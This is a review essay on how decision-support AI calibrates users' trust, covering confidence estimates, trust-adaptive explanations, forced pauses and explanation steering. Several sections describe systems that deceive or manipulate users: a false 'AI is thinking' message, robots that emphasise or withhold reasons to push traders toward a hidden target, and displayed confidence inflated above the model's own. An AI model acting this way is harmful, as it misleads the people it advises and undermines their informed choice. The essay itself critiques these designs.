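In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate both the user's and the system's chance of being right on each case. Participants used five facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The researchers fitted a decision tree to those answers, turned it into if-then rules, and let the participant correct the rules.

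For a new case, the program finds the ten most similar people whose incomes it already has. It applies the participant's rules to them and counts how often the rules give the right answer. Closer matches count for more. A neighbour at distance *d* gets the weight

$$w=\frac{2}{2+d}$$

and the rest of its contribution is 50%, the accuracy of a guess. At distance 2, for example, the weight is one half, so a right answer counts as 0.75 and a wrong one as 0.25. If all ten neighbours were at that distance and the rules got eight of them right, the participant's estimated chance would be 65%. The program would then favour the system's answer if its confidence were 68%. The usual method, which trusts the system only above a fixed confidence such as 70%, would favour the participant.

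Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people, using cases on which the system was right 70% of the time and people were about equally accurate. When the two disagree on such cases, the disagreement formula gives each even odds of being right. The new method did better than the fixed threshold, picking the right party in 76.4% of the cases where only one was right, compared with 66.7%, but it was still wrong in nearly a quarter of them. Its estimates of people's accuracy also had a correlation of only 0.48 with their actual accuracy, and that figure was calculated across people, not individual cases.

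In a small study by the same researchers, people's self-reported confidence had no statistically detectable relation to their accuracy, so asking people how sure they are may not work. In a later experiment, the 293 participants relied on the system more appropriately when the estimates were used than when only the system's confidence was shown, especially when the system was wrong. Ma and colleagues warn against simply displaying the estimates in medicine, because a doctor could become falsely confident if the program overestimated their ability.

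Another approach records which mistakes a person tends to make. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine a person's answer with a model's probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the person says *i*, the probability that the true answer is *y* is

$$P(y\mid i)=\frac{\varphi_{iy}\,m_y}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,m_k}$$

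Here *m* is the model's calibrated probability for an answer, and φ is how often this person says *i* when that answer is true. If a question has two options and the person is equally accurate whichever one is true, this reduces to the disagreement formula.

Its advantage appears when people are more accurate on one diagnosis than the other. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model gives laryngitis 80% and pharyngitis 20%, and the doctor says pharyngitis. One doctor says this in 90% of true pharyngitis cases but also in 50% of laryngitis cases, so the probability of laryngitis is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.18), or 69%. A second doctor says it less often, in 50% of true pharyngitis cases and 10% of laryngitis cases, so the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 44%. If the two illnesses are equally common, both doctors are right 70% of the time, but probably only the first should reconsider.

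Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs that online workers had labelled. On the first, the workers made errors on 4.62% of images and the model on 6.10%, while the combination made errors on 2.85%. On the second, a set of distorted photographs, the error rates were 9.99% for the workers, 11.1% for the model and 6.62% for the combination. The model helped even though it was less accurate than the workers, because its confidence indicated when to rely on it. Ten examples with known answers were enough to fit the combination. The combination mostly copied the model if the model was overconfident, and mostly copied the person if the model was underconfident.

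The method assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's answer and the model's are independent. When both rely on the same evidence, the method counts that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination on the distorted photographs, which people and the model were both shown in full. The best-calibrated model did produce the best combination when the model was given pictures of skin lesions and a simulated human was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Double counting is a concern in diagnosis because the doctor and the system often use the same notes. People can also double count. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models users who treat advice as new evidence when it rests partly on what they already know, and finds that they can do better with the advice than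 either they or the system would alone only if the overlap isn't too large.

### How well people choose for themselves

In practice, the user usually decides whether to trust their own judgment or the machine's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

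The result depended on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss illustrates both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
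| Classifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the users' and the AI's errors were independent, always siding with whichever was right would have given about 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird-watchers came close to that limit, but the review readers fell far short of it and did worse than if they had copied the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, users who are weaker at the task than the system most need help deciding whether to trust themselves or the system, and they are also the least able to check an explanation.

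In this meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference on average, but there are reasons to treat that result as provisional. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss against the better party disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the meta-analysis's 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answers during the task. Explanations were associated with a loss against the better party when participants didn't get this feedback (*g* = −0.31) and a gain when they did (*g* = 0.3), although the uncertainty range for the gain included zero. People may need to find out when explanations have misled them before they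 can use them well. However, none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about them could explain the difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and reports much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but that doesn't show that they helped people choose correctly between their own judgment and the AI's, and the link may reflect other features of the studies. AI agents did the screening and data extraction, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage.

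### Inferring trust from behaviour

Srinivasan and Thomason's adjustments depend on users' own trust ratings. A working system would often have to infer trust from behaviour, so they tested whether this was possible. They built five estimators using 45 user sessions and tried them on 30 others, a total of 900 interactions. The simplest used the system's accuracy over the last five cases. Another compared the system's record with the user's. Two kept a running score that rose when the system was right and fell when it was wrong. The last used a regression model to predict how each interaction would change the user's trust.

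None of the estimators worked well. Their correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the estimators detected moments of low or high trust. This score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best scores were 0.50 for low trust and just under 0.50 for high trust, from different estimators.

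An F1 of 0.5 could mean that half the alarms are false and half the real cases are missed. Suppose that users have low trust in 20 of 100 disagreements over the science questions. The system would raise 20 alarms, 10 of them false, and would miss 10 distrustful users. Its advice would be right in about 55% of the disagreements, so only five or six of the 20 supporting explanations would go to a distrustful user who was rejecting correct advice. Another four or five would lead a distrustful user into a mistake, if they had any effect. The other ten would go to users who didn't distrust the system and may have been about to accept its advice anyway.

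Those last ten explanations can be harmful. In the diagnosis experiment, doctors who saw a supporting explanation every time made less accurate decisions than those who saw none. Mistaking high trust for low is a worse error, because the user then gets reasons to believe the system when they should get reasons to doubt it under the rule.

Asking for a rating avoids most of the false alarms but requires an extra question. It also doesn't show whether the user or the system is right. A user's trust can be low because the system has been performing badly, and Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may be fine when the system is much more accurate than the user. Their participants also learned the correct answer after each case, so they had feedback on which to base their trust. A doctor, by contrast, may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a diagnosis was right.

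### Mistakes, justified distrust and different values

A doctor who rejects the system's advice may have made a mistake of fact, such as overlooking the boy's hoarse voice, and explanations can help most with mistakes of this kind. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from the patient's record and the model's output cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help real doctors only because they don't extract everything from the record themselves, and it does so when it points out a symptom they overlooked.

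The doctor may instead have good reason to distrust the system. Perhaps it has misdiagnosed several small children that month, or the doctor has noticed that it gives odd results for patients from one clinic. More reasons for laryngitis wouldn't address that distrust, and a persuasive explanation could lead the doctor to abandon a sound judgement. The doctor needs to see the system's record on similar patients. If that record is bad, the developer should correct the system instead of trying to change the doctor's mind.

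Doctors can also agree with the system about the facts and still prefer a different action. Guo and colleagues consider whether to perform a biopsy, an invasive test. They score a biopsy as 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it finds nothing, and they score not doing one as ε, a value between 0 and 1. The biopsy is the better choice when the probability of disease is greater than ε. Suppose everyone agrees that this probability is 40%. A system whose designers set ε at 0.3 will recommend the biopsy, but a doctor who sets it at 0.5, perhaps because the patient is frail, will decline.

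The disagreement formula doesn't apply to this dispute, because neither party is wrong about the disease. If the 40% figure is correct, changing the doctor's beliefs would change the decision only by making the risk seem higher than it is. The designers could argue openly for a lower ε, but that argument is about how much a needless biopsy matters, and having a more accurate model gives them no special authority on that question.

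A system can partly separate these cases by asking the doctor for more than a decision. If the doctor gives about the same probability of disease as the system, the dispute is probably about values. If the probabilities differ, the system can ask whether the doctor disagrees about the patient or doubts the tool. The answers won't always be reliable, since people may not know why they distrust something, and a doctor who has overlooked a symptom can't report the oversight. But low trust and rejected advice look the same in all three situations, so a system that observes only those can't determine whether there is a mistake to correct.

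## Adding reasons, counter-reasons or pauses

A system that can't tell whether a doctor has made a mistake can still respond cautiously by leaving its recommendation and confidence figure as they are and adding, for example, a paragraph of reasons, a paragraph of doubts, or a few seconds during which the doctor can't submit an answer. A doctor who was right to disagree then still has all the information that led to the disagreement. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the source of the laryngitis example, are the most direct test of this approach.

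### Reasons at low trust and doubts at high trust

Each participant worked through 30 problems, choosing an answer before and after seeing the system's advice. After each problem, they rated their trust out of 10, and this rating determined what the system would add to the next one. Each condition had either 30 lay users answering science questions or 20 doctors making diagnoses.

Before testing any adjustment, the researchers checked whether trust predicted behaviour. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the system's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Average acceptance of the advice rose almost in step with trust, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the task. (These correlations compare averages for each trust level, so individual decisions are harder to predict than they suggest.)

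The researchers first tested supporting explanations and counter-explanations separately. Neither changed the displayed answer or confidence. The prompt for the counter-explanations required GPT-4o to keep endorsing the answer, so the counter-explanation in the boy's case first presents acute laryngitis as correct and then gives reasons to doubt it.

| Added text | Shown when trust is | Error it targets | Combined error | Final accuracy |
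|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | below 5 | under-reliance down 13–31% | down 9–38% | up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | above 8 | over-reliance down 10–23% | down 19–36% | up 8–20% |

These figures cover only initial disagreements, and compare users who got the added text with users at the same trust levels who saw only the answer and confidence. The ranges span three settings: diagnosis, science questions, and science questions with the overconfident assistant. "Combined error" is the under-reliance rate plus the over-reliance rate. For the invented doctor at the start, it would be 70% (30% plus 40%). All the improvements from counter-explanations and most of those from supporting explanations were statistically significant.

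The gain from supporting explanations is a little surprising, because the same prompt produced a convincing paragraph whether the advice was right or wrong. If the effect is real, the paragraphs must have corrected mistaken rejections more often than they caused mistaken acceptances. The largest improvements came with the overconfident assistant, which also had the most moments of low user trust.

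Showing the same texts on every problem worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, as noted earlier, and increased under-reliance among distrustful users on the science questions with the calibrated assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and highly trusting users of the overconfident assistant did worse with constant ones than with none.

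Another experiment used both rules in the same session. Lay users and doctors each had higher accuracy and lower combined error than with either rule alone.

A doctor who reads either paragraph can check it against the patient's record and medical knowledge. The boy does have a hoarse voice, and laryngitis does cause hoarseness. But the doctor can't check whether the hoarseness affected the system's answer. Unless someone mentions it, the doctor also won't know that the system would have shown a paragraph for the opposite side at a different trust level.

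### The test with a real language model

The assistant in those experiments was simulated, so Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. It answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. Users saw the most common answer as the recommendation and its share of the ten answers as the confidence. If seven runs chose one answer and three chose the other, users saw the first answer with 70% confidence.

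When a user's trust was low, the system added the reasoning from a run that reached the recommended answer. When trust was high, it added the reasoning from a run that reached the other answer, if there was one. Thirty people used this version, and another thirty saw only the answer and confidence.

| At low or high trust | Answer and confidence only | With added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
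| Combined error | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Under-reliance (trust below 5) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance (trust above 8) | 56.4% | 42.4% |

This version also reflects the model's uncertainty more honestly than the simulated one, because a counter-explanation could appear only if the model had reached the other answer at least once. If all ten runs agreed, the system didn't invent one. The written reasoning may still not show what produced each answer, but at least it came from the same process as the answer.

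An improvement of 9.4 percentage points at extreme trust is much smaller when averaged over a whole session. If users and the system disagree on 43% of questions, as the earlier calculation implied for the simulated assistant, and trust is extreme in a third of those disagreements, the adjustment affects about 14% of questions and raises overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. That may still be worthwhile in medicine, but this experiment included no doctors because the researchers couldn't recruit enough. It also had no group that saw the added reasoning every time, so it doesn't show whether a real model's explanations work better when shown only occasionally.

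### How far to believe the gains

Participants got immediate feedback on every answer, which is one reason for caution. Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results only in studies that gave such feedback. The stakes were also low. The researchers paid ten cents per correct answer, and the doctors diagnosed synthetic patients with one of just eleven conditions.

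The comparisons at low trust are also weakened because an adjustment can change a user's trust, and so change which later cases count as low-trust. If good explanations quickly win back users who had lost trust through bad luck, those users leave the low-trust group in the adjusted condition but stay in it in the other, so the two groups no longer contain similar people. Comparing accuracy over all disagreements avoids most of this problem. The gains in that comparison are smaller, as expected, because the system behaves identically in both conditions when trust is moderate.

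A few distrustful users can also supply a large share of the low-trust cases. Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the analysis after averaging each person's results and leaving out anyone with fewer than three relevant cases. The trends were similar, but most conditions then had fewer than ten people for each error rate and fewer than five for the combined error, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

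Requiring users to report their trust seems to have done little harm by itself. In a separate comparison on the science task, users who had to report it over-relied on 34.8% of wrong answers, compared with 37.2% for users who didn't.

The most serious limitation is that the supporting explanations came with a delay. To encourage people to read them, the researchers blocked the final choice until 15 seconds after the advice appeared. Users who got no explanation didn't have to wait. Distrustful users might have done better because of the explanation, because of the extra time, or because the extra time made them read the explanation.

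Some evidence suggests that the wait doesn't explain the whole effect. Users who saw a supporting explanation on every problem had the same delay, yet with the calibrated assistant they rejected more correct science answers at low trust. But settling the question would require a group of distrustful users who waited 15 seconds after the advice and got no new text, and the experiment had no such group. A designer considering supporting explanations would do well to run that comparison first, since a pause costs less than generating a paragraph and adds no text that could contain a medical error.

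### Pauses, true and false

Srinivasan and Thomason tested two delays without added explanations on the science questions. When trust was above 8, the system showed its advice, asked the user to consider it carefully and blocked the final choice for 10 seconds. This reduced combined error and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the system displayed "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before giving its advice. This delay did not improve accuracy or reduce error, even among the distrustful users who saw the message.

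The message was also false, because the system did no additional reasoning. The researchers hoped it would make the advice seem better considered. Users can't check such a claim from the screen, and in this case the deception brought no benefit. The forced pause involved no claim about the system and gave users more time to examine the same facts.

The pause is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts quick decisions so that people think more carefully. Doctors already use some of these, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 online participants. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

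Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw everything at once. They also found the right ingredient 27% of the time in those cases, compared with 8%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

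However, forcing didn't improve performance overall. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. The study doesn't report a test of that difference, but it is what one would expect if people who think harder about advice sometimes reject good advice as well as bad.

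The 30-second wait came with the message "AI is processing the image", which was false, like "AI is thinking". Asking people to decide first involves no deception. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so there is no sign that designers need the false message to get the benefit.

That may also explain why the fake thinking message failed later. A delay before the advice can give people time to form an opinion, but Srinivasan and Thomason's users had already chosen an answer before every piece of advice, so the delay gave them nothing new to do. The forced pause came after the advice, when users could compare it with their own answer. The two messages also had different aims, since one study was trying to reduce over-reliance and the other under-reliance. Because they answered first, all of Srinivasan and Thomason's users, including those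 who got no adjustment, were already in one of the forcing designs. The gains in their experiments came on top of any effect of that design.

Forcing reduces users' goodwill. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When participants had to find the ingredient, forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not statistically significant. The people who gained most were already better at the task, and they were also the ones whose trust in the system fell.

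Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason's pause at high trust is one version of this, but it requires knowing the user's trust, which their estimators couldn't infer well from behaviour. A hospital could instead trigger the pause when a doctor is about to accept a diagnosis that the system gives low confidence. This wouldn't require estimating the doctor's trust, and it would delay the decision when the advice is most likely to be wrong.

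### Whether people read what the system adds

An added paragraph can only help through its content if people read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who were shown it did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

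These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The hidden instruction appeared on an easy case where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. They took roughly 46% less time over the final choice when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. Adjustments for distrustful users mostly matter in disagreements, when people pay more attention. Still, the median time for a final choice was only 5.9 seconds. If doctors behave at all similarly, a compulsory 15 seconds is a large change in itself.

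Professionals in a realistic setting may look at explanations and still decide the same way they would have without them. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied 16 hospital staff, twelve of whom planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants. An AI system proposed six changes to a rota, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants could accept or decline each one. Every participant used the system both with and without a short reason for each change, for example "reduction of overstaffing".

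Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with the reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same. Most of those who engaged with the explanations said they found them useful, and some said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

Eye-tracking showed that the reasons changed where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons partly replaced checking the rota, and served more as reassurance than as evidence. That would be worrying, because the rota is where a planner could discover that a suggestion was bad. But the list may simply have taken longer to read because it had more words.

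The result is a good reason not to assume that explanations change decisions, but it isn't strong evidence that they never do. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't score their quality, so explanations could have helped people choose better suggestions without changing the total. The system also gave everyone the same reasons, regardless of what they thought of the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that explanations have the least effect when given this way.

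The same study shows how added information can fail when people misread it. The rota system forecast how much nursing care the ward would need, and one version drew a band around the forecast to show uncertainty. A wide band meant an uncertain forecast, but participants often picked out the day when the band reached its highest point, so many of them couldn't check how sure the system was. An explanatory note did not fix this, and participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale.

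### Answering the mistake a user is likely to make

An explanation supporting a diagnosis of laryngitis may mostly cover facts the doctor already accepts, like the fever and the recent cold. The doctor wants to know why the diagnosis isn't pharyngitis. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) designed explanations to answer this kind of question. Their system predicts what a person would probably choose and explains only the differences between that choice and its own.

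They tested it on 628 people who had to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggests pilates and tells the user that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary, one-sided explanation instead lists everything about pilates that suits Natalie, including the group classes and the gentle intensity.

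To find the differences, the system compares the two exercises on each consideration *c*:

$$\Delta_c = w_c\,\big[g_c(P)-g_c(Q)\big]$$

Here P is the system's choice, Q is the predicted human choice, *g* measures how well an exercise suits the character on that consideration, and *w* is the weight an exercise expert's past choices imply for the consideration. As a made-up example with all weights equal to 1, suppose pilates scores 0.4 for muscle and 0.9 for flexibility, while resistance training scores 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are −0.5 and +0.8. If both exercises suit Natalie's taste for group activities equally, that difference is zero and the explanation leaves it out. GPT-4 turns the remaining differences into prose, including the negative one, so the user learns what is good about the rejected option.

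The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people learned from this. Participants did five problems without help, 14 with the system and then another five without help. Taking the first five into account, these were the average scores on the last five:

| Help during the middle 14 problems | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
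| Contrast with the user's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

The predicted contrast beat the one-sided explanation by a statistically significant eight points, or about 0.4 of a question out of five. People made equally accurate decisions with either explanation while they had the system's help. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from anticipating the right misconception, because the advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant.

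Contrasting the system's choice with the user's own first choice requires no prediction, but it did not work significantly better or worse than using a predicted choice or giving a one-sided explanation. One reason could be that users who had already agreed with the system got a one-sided explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. Users of the first-choice version also felt less competent and less free than users of the predicted version, perhaps because the system seemed to be correcting their work.

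This approach suits designers who would prefer not to monitor individual users. Buçinca and colleagues trained the prediction on other people's unaided answers and used the same prediction for everyone. A diagnostic system could learn from old cases that doctors often mistake laryngitis for pharyngitis, and address that confusion without inferring anything about the doctor using it. Strictly speaking, this is hardly an adjustment to a user's judgement, although it serves the same purpose.

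Users can check most of what such an explanation contains, such as whether pilates improves flexibility and whether Natalie wants that. But they have to trust the statement about what many people would choose. In the condition with random alternatives, the screen also described those alternatives as what many people would choose, which was often untrue.

The system's mistakes are harder to catch. It was right on 71.4% of problems, and when it was wrong, it recommended the predicted human mistake and compared it with the second most likely mistake, so both options on the screen were wrong. A contrast draws attention to two possibilities and away from the others, which could be dangerous in diagnosis if the doctor was considering a third illness that was the right one. A link to the remaining diagnoses would reduce that risk.

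The finding about skill matters because people who understand the task better can judge later advice for themselves, including advice that is wrong. But Buçinca and colleagues gave the final test right after the training, so they did not measure whether the learning lasted.

### Letting users say which reasons matter

A system can also ask people which considerations they find relevant and use the answers to decide which of the model's reasons to show. *Selective Explanations* (2023) tests this in two studies. In the first, participants gave their own input, either by criticising explanations or by answering an open-ended question. In the second, participants saw explanations chosen with input from a panel of similar people. The method shows promise in reducing over-reliance and improving decisions.

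Part of the benefit seems to come from giving the input rather than from the selection it produces. That would fit the research on cognitive forcing, since a doctor who has to say which symptoms matter has already started to think about the diagnosis. If so, a hospital could get some of the benefit by asking doctors which symptoms matter and then showing them all the same full explanation.

Selecting which reasons to show can hide an important one, a risk that added paragraphs and pauses don't carry. Suppose a doctor says the symptoms that matter are voice, fever and tonsil pain, so the system shows the model's weights for those three and leaves out the clinic that sent the record. If the clinic drove the recommendation, the doctor would see accurate weights but miss the main reason to reject the advice. The doctor could check for this if the screen also showed what share of the total weight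 the three symptoms account for and offered the rest on request. If the share were only 20%, the doctor would have good reason to open the full list.

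## Selecting, emphasising or altering what the explanation says

Choosing what to show by asking doctors which symptoms matter can accidentally leave the clinic out of the explanation. A designer can also use steering, which means choosing or changing an explanation based on its predicted effect on the user's decision. Steering ranges from drawing attention to some of the model's reasons while keeping them all in place, to replacing those reasons with numbers chosen only for their effect.

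### Emphasising the reasons that will move the user

*Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes DynEmph, a system that decides which explanations a robot should stress. Participants traded one company's shares in a 45-day simulation, starting with a million yen of pretend money. Each day, a robot in a video presented a price chart and an AI model's predicted chances that the price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2%, or do neither. It then read out reasons for each outcome, which the language model GPT-4V had generated from the chart. To stress a reason, the robot raised its voice, swung its left arm and lit up the rims of its eyes.

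DynEmph has two parts. A user model, trained on the trades of earlier participants, predicts how many shares this user will hold after hearing the explanations with a given pattern of emphasis. A separate trading program works out how many shares the user should hold. The system then compares seven patterns (no emphasis, or emphasis on the reasons for one or two of the outcomes) and uses the one that should bring the user closest to the program's figure:

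$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x \sum_d P(d_u=d\mid c,x)\,\lvert d-d_{AI}\rvert$$

Here x is the pattern of emphasis, c is the situation, including the user's trades so far, d_u is the number of shares the user will hold, and d_AI is the number the program favours. Suppose the program favours 300 shares. With no emphasis, the user model predicts that this user will hold 100 or 300, with equal probability, so the expected gap is 100 shares. If the robot stresses the reasons for a rise, the model predicts 300 or 400, again with equal probability. The expected gap falls to 50, so the robot stresses those reasons.

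The formula does not account for whether the reasons for a rise are good or whether they match how the prediction model works. Fukuchi and Yamada also did not show users the target figure of 300. They left it out to protect users' autonomy, in the spirit of libertarian paternalism, but it is hard to disagree openly with a target you have not seen.

They compared several ways of choosing the emphasis:

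| What the robot stressed | People | Average final assets (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 1,007,900 |
| Reasons for the most probable outcome | 37 | 1,008,700 |
| Outcomes drawn at random, using the AI's probabilities | 88 | 1,015,200 |
| DynEmph with the trading program | 51 | 1,011,400 |
| DynEmph with perfect knowledge of the next day's price | 53 | 1,026,300 |

The practical version of DynEmph did slightly worse than random emphasis, by 3,800 yen. Individual results varied so much that this difference could easily be chance, and the two groups took part in separate experiments. Fukuchi and Yamada consider the idea proven by the version with perfect foresight, but its lead over random emphasis is only about 1.7 times the standard error (the usual threshold is about two), and no real system knows tomorrow's price. The users steered by the trading program made 11,400 yen on average,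 about an eighth of the 90,000 yen the program earned when it traded alone.

To find out why, Fukuchi and Yamada (*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, 2024) sorted the 51 users of the practical version into four groups by their daily trades. The 16 "AI-aligned" users kept closest to the program's hidden target and earned the most. The 14 "Delayed" users broadly followed the target but sold too slowly when it dropped sharply, so they lost money. The ten "Cautious" users traded least and followed the target less closely than the Delayed group, but earned more, ranking second overall.

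The remaining 11 were the "Contrarians", who did worst. In the first half of the simulation, they tended to buy when the program was steering them to sell, and to sell when it was steering them to buy. When a user's holding was far from the target, DynEmph tended to stress the same outcome day after day. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that after a few bad tips, these users noticed the pressure and resisted it.

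If this is right, the user model was wrong about how the Contrarians would react. A more accurate model would have made the system more effective with them but its explanations more perverse, because the robot would have stressed the reasons for a fall whenever the program was trying to get them to buy. The objective allows this because it scores an explanation only by where the user ends up.

The variety among the four groups is weak evidence that the system left people free to choose, although Fukuchi and Yamada interpret it that way. Their clustering method returns four groups whenever researchers set the number to four, and the analysis had no comparison group without emphasis. In the earlier experiment, final assets varied more among people who heard no emphasis than among those who heard random emphasis (standard deviations of about 39,000 and 28,000 yen). Emphasis seemed to reduce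 both the number of people who did badly and the number who did very well.

### Leaving some explanations out

With DynEmph, users still hear every reason. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes an earlier system, X-Selector, that decides which reasons users get. For each trading day, it had three salience maps of the chart, one for each outcome, and six written sentences. It could show or hide each of these nine items, giving 2⁹ = 512 combinations. On each of the 60 days, users made one order before seeing the prediction and explanations and another afterwards.

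X-Selector's objective is a little different from DynEmph's. It picks the combination that minimises

$$\bigl\lvert E[d_u\mid c,x]-E[d_{AI}\mid c]\bigr\rvert$$

which is the distance between the user's average predicted holding and the program's. Suppose again that the target is 300 shares, and that some combination would lead half of all such users to hold 100 and the other half 500. Their average is 300, so the combination gets a perfect score, although nobody would be within 200 shares of the target. DynEmph's formula would put the gap at 200.

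X-Selector sometimes withheld a reason because it would have been too convincing. For example, when the trading program's target was a modest purchase, X-Selector might show only the salience map for a rise and leave out the sentences because they could have led the user to buy more. The user would see a weak case for buying without knowing that the system had a stronger one.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested X-Selector in two periods, which they chose based on how accurate the AI's predictions had been. In the first, the predictions were right 75% of the time. The 39 users whom X-Selector steered followed the hidden target more closely than users who saw all nine explanations or only those for the most probable outcome, and they generally made more money. In the second, the predictions were right a third of the time, no better than guessing among three outcomes. Steering brought the 35 users in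 this period no closer to the target, and they did worse than users who saw all nine explanations.

This makes sense if the reasons against the system's view mostly distract users when the system is right and protect them when it is wrong. A designer could select reasons during periods when the system is accurate and show all of them when it isn't, but would need to know which kind of period it is. Fukuchi and Yamada knew because they used past prices. They suggest making the guidance more neutral when the AI is less accurate, which seems sensible to the extent that designers can measure its accuracy in time.

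The user model's predictions were also rough. Their correlation with the trades people made was 0.43, so the model accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. A system can apparently influence people's decisions somewhat even when it predicts them poorly.

### Changing the displayed confidence

Emphasis and selection leave each statement unchanged, but Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, altered the confidence the AI displayed. Their participants answered two-option questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from, by moving a pointer along a scale. They then saw the AI's advice as a marker on the same scale, whose position showed the AI's confidence, and could move their pointer again.

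People left their answers alone about half the time. The researchers therefore built a user model in two stages, which first predicts whether someone will move at all and then how far. Using this model, they looked for the displayed confidence that would lead to the most accurate final answers. If p is the AI's real confidence in its recommended answer and q the confidence on the screen, the rule is

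$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

with a and b fitted to the user model's predictions. The recommended answer always stays the same. To see what the rule does, take a = 1 and b = 1 (invented values). A real confidence of 60% then appears as 80%, 80% appears as 92%, and 95% as 98%. Even advice that is little better than a coin toss appears with at least 73%.

Higher numbers still mean greater confidence, so the alteration keeps some information. A user who knew a and b could calculate the original figure. But if the user doesn't know them, showing 92% when the AI's confidence is 80% misreports that confidence.

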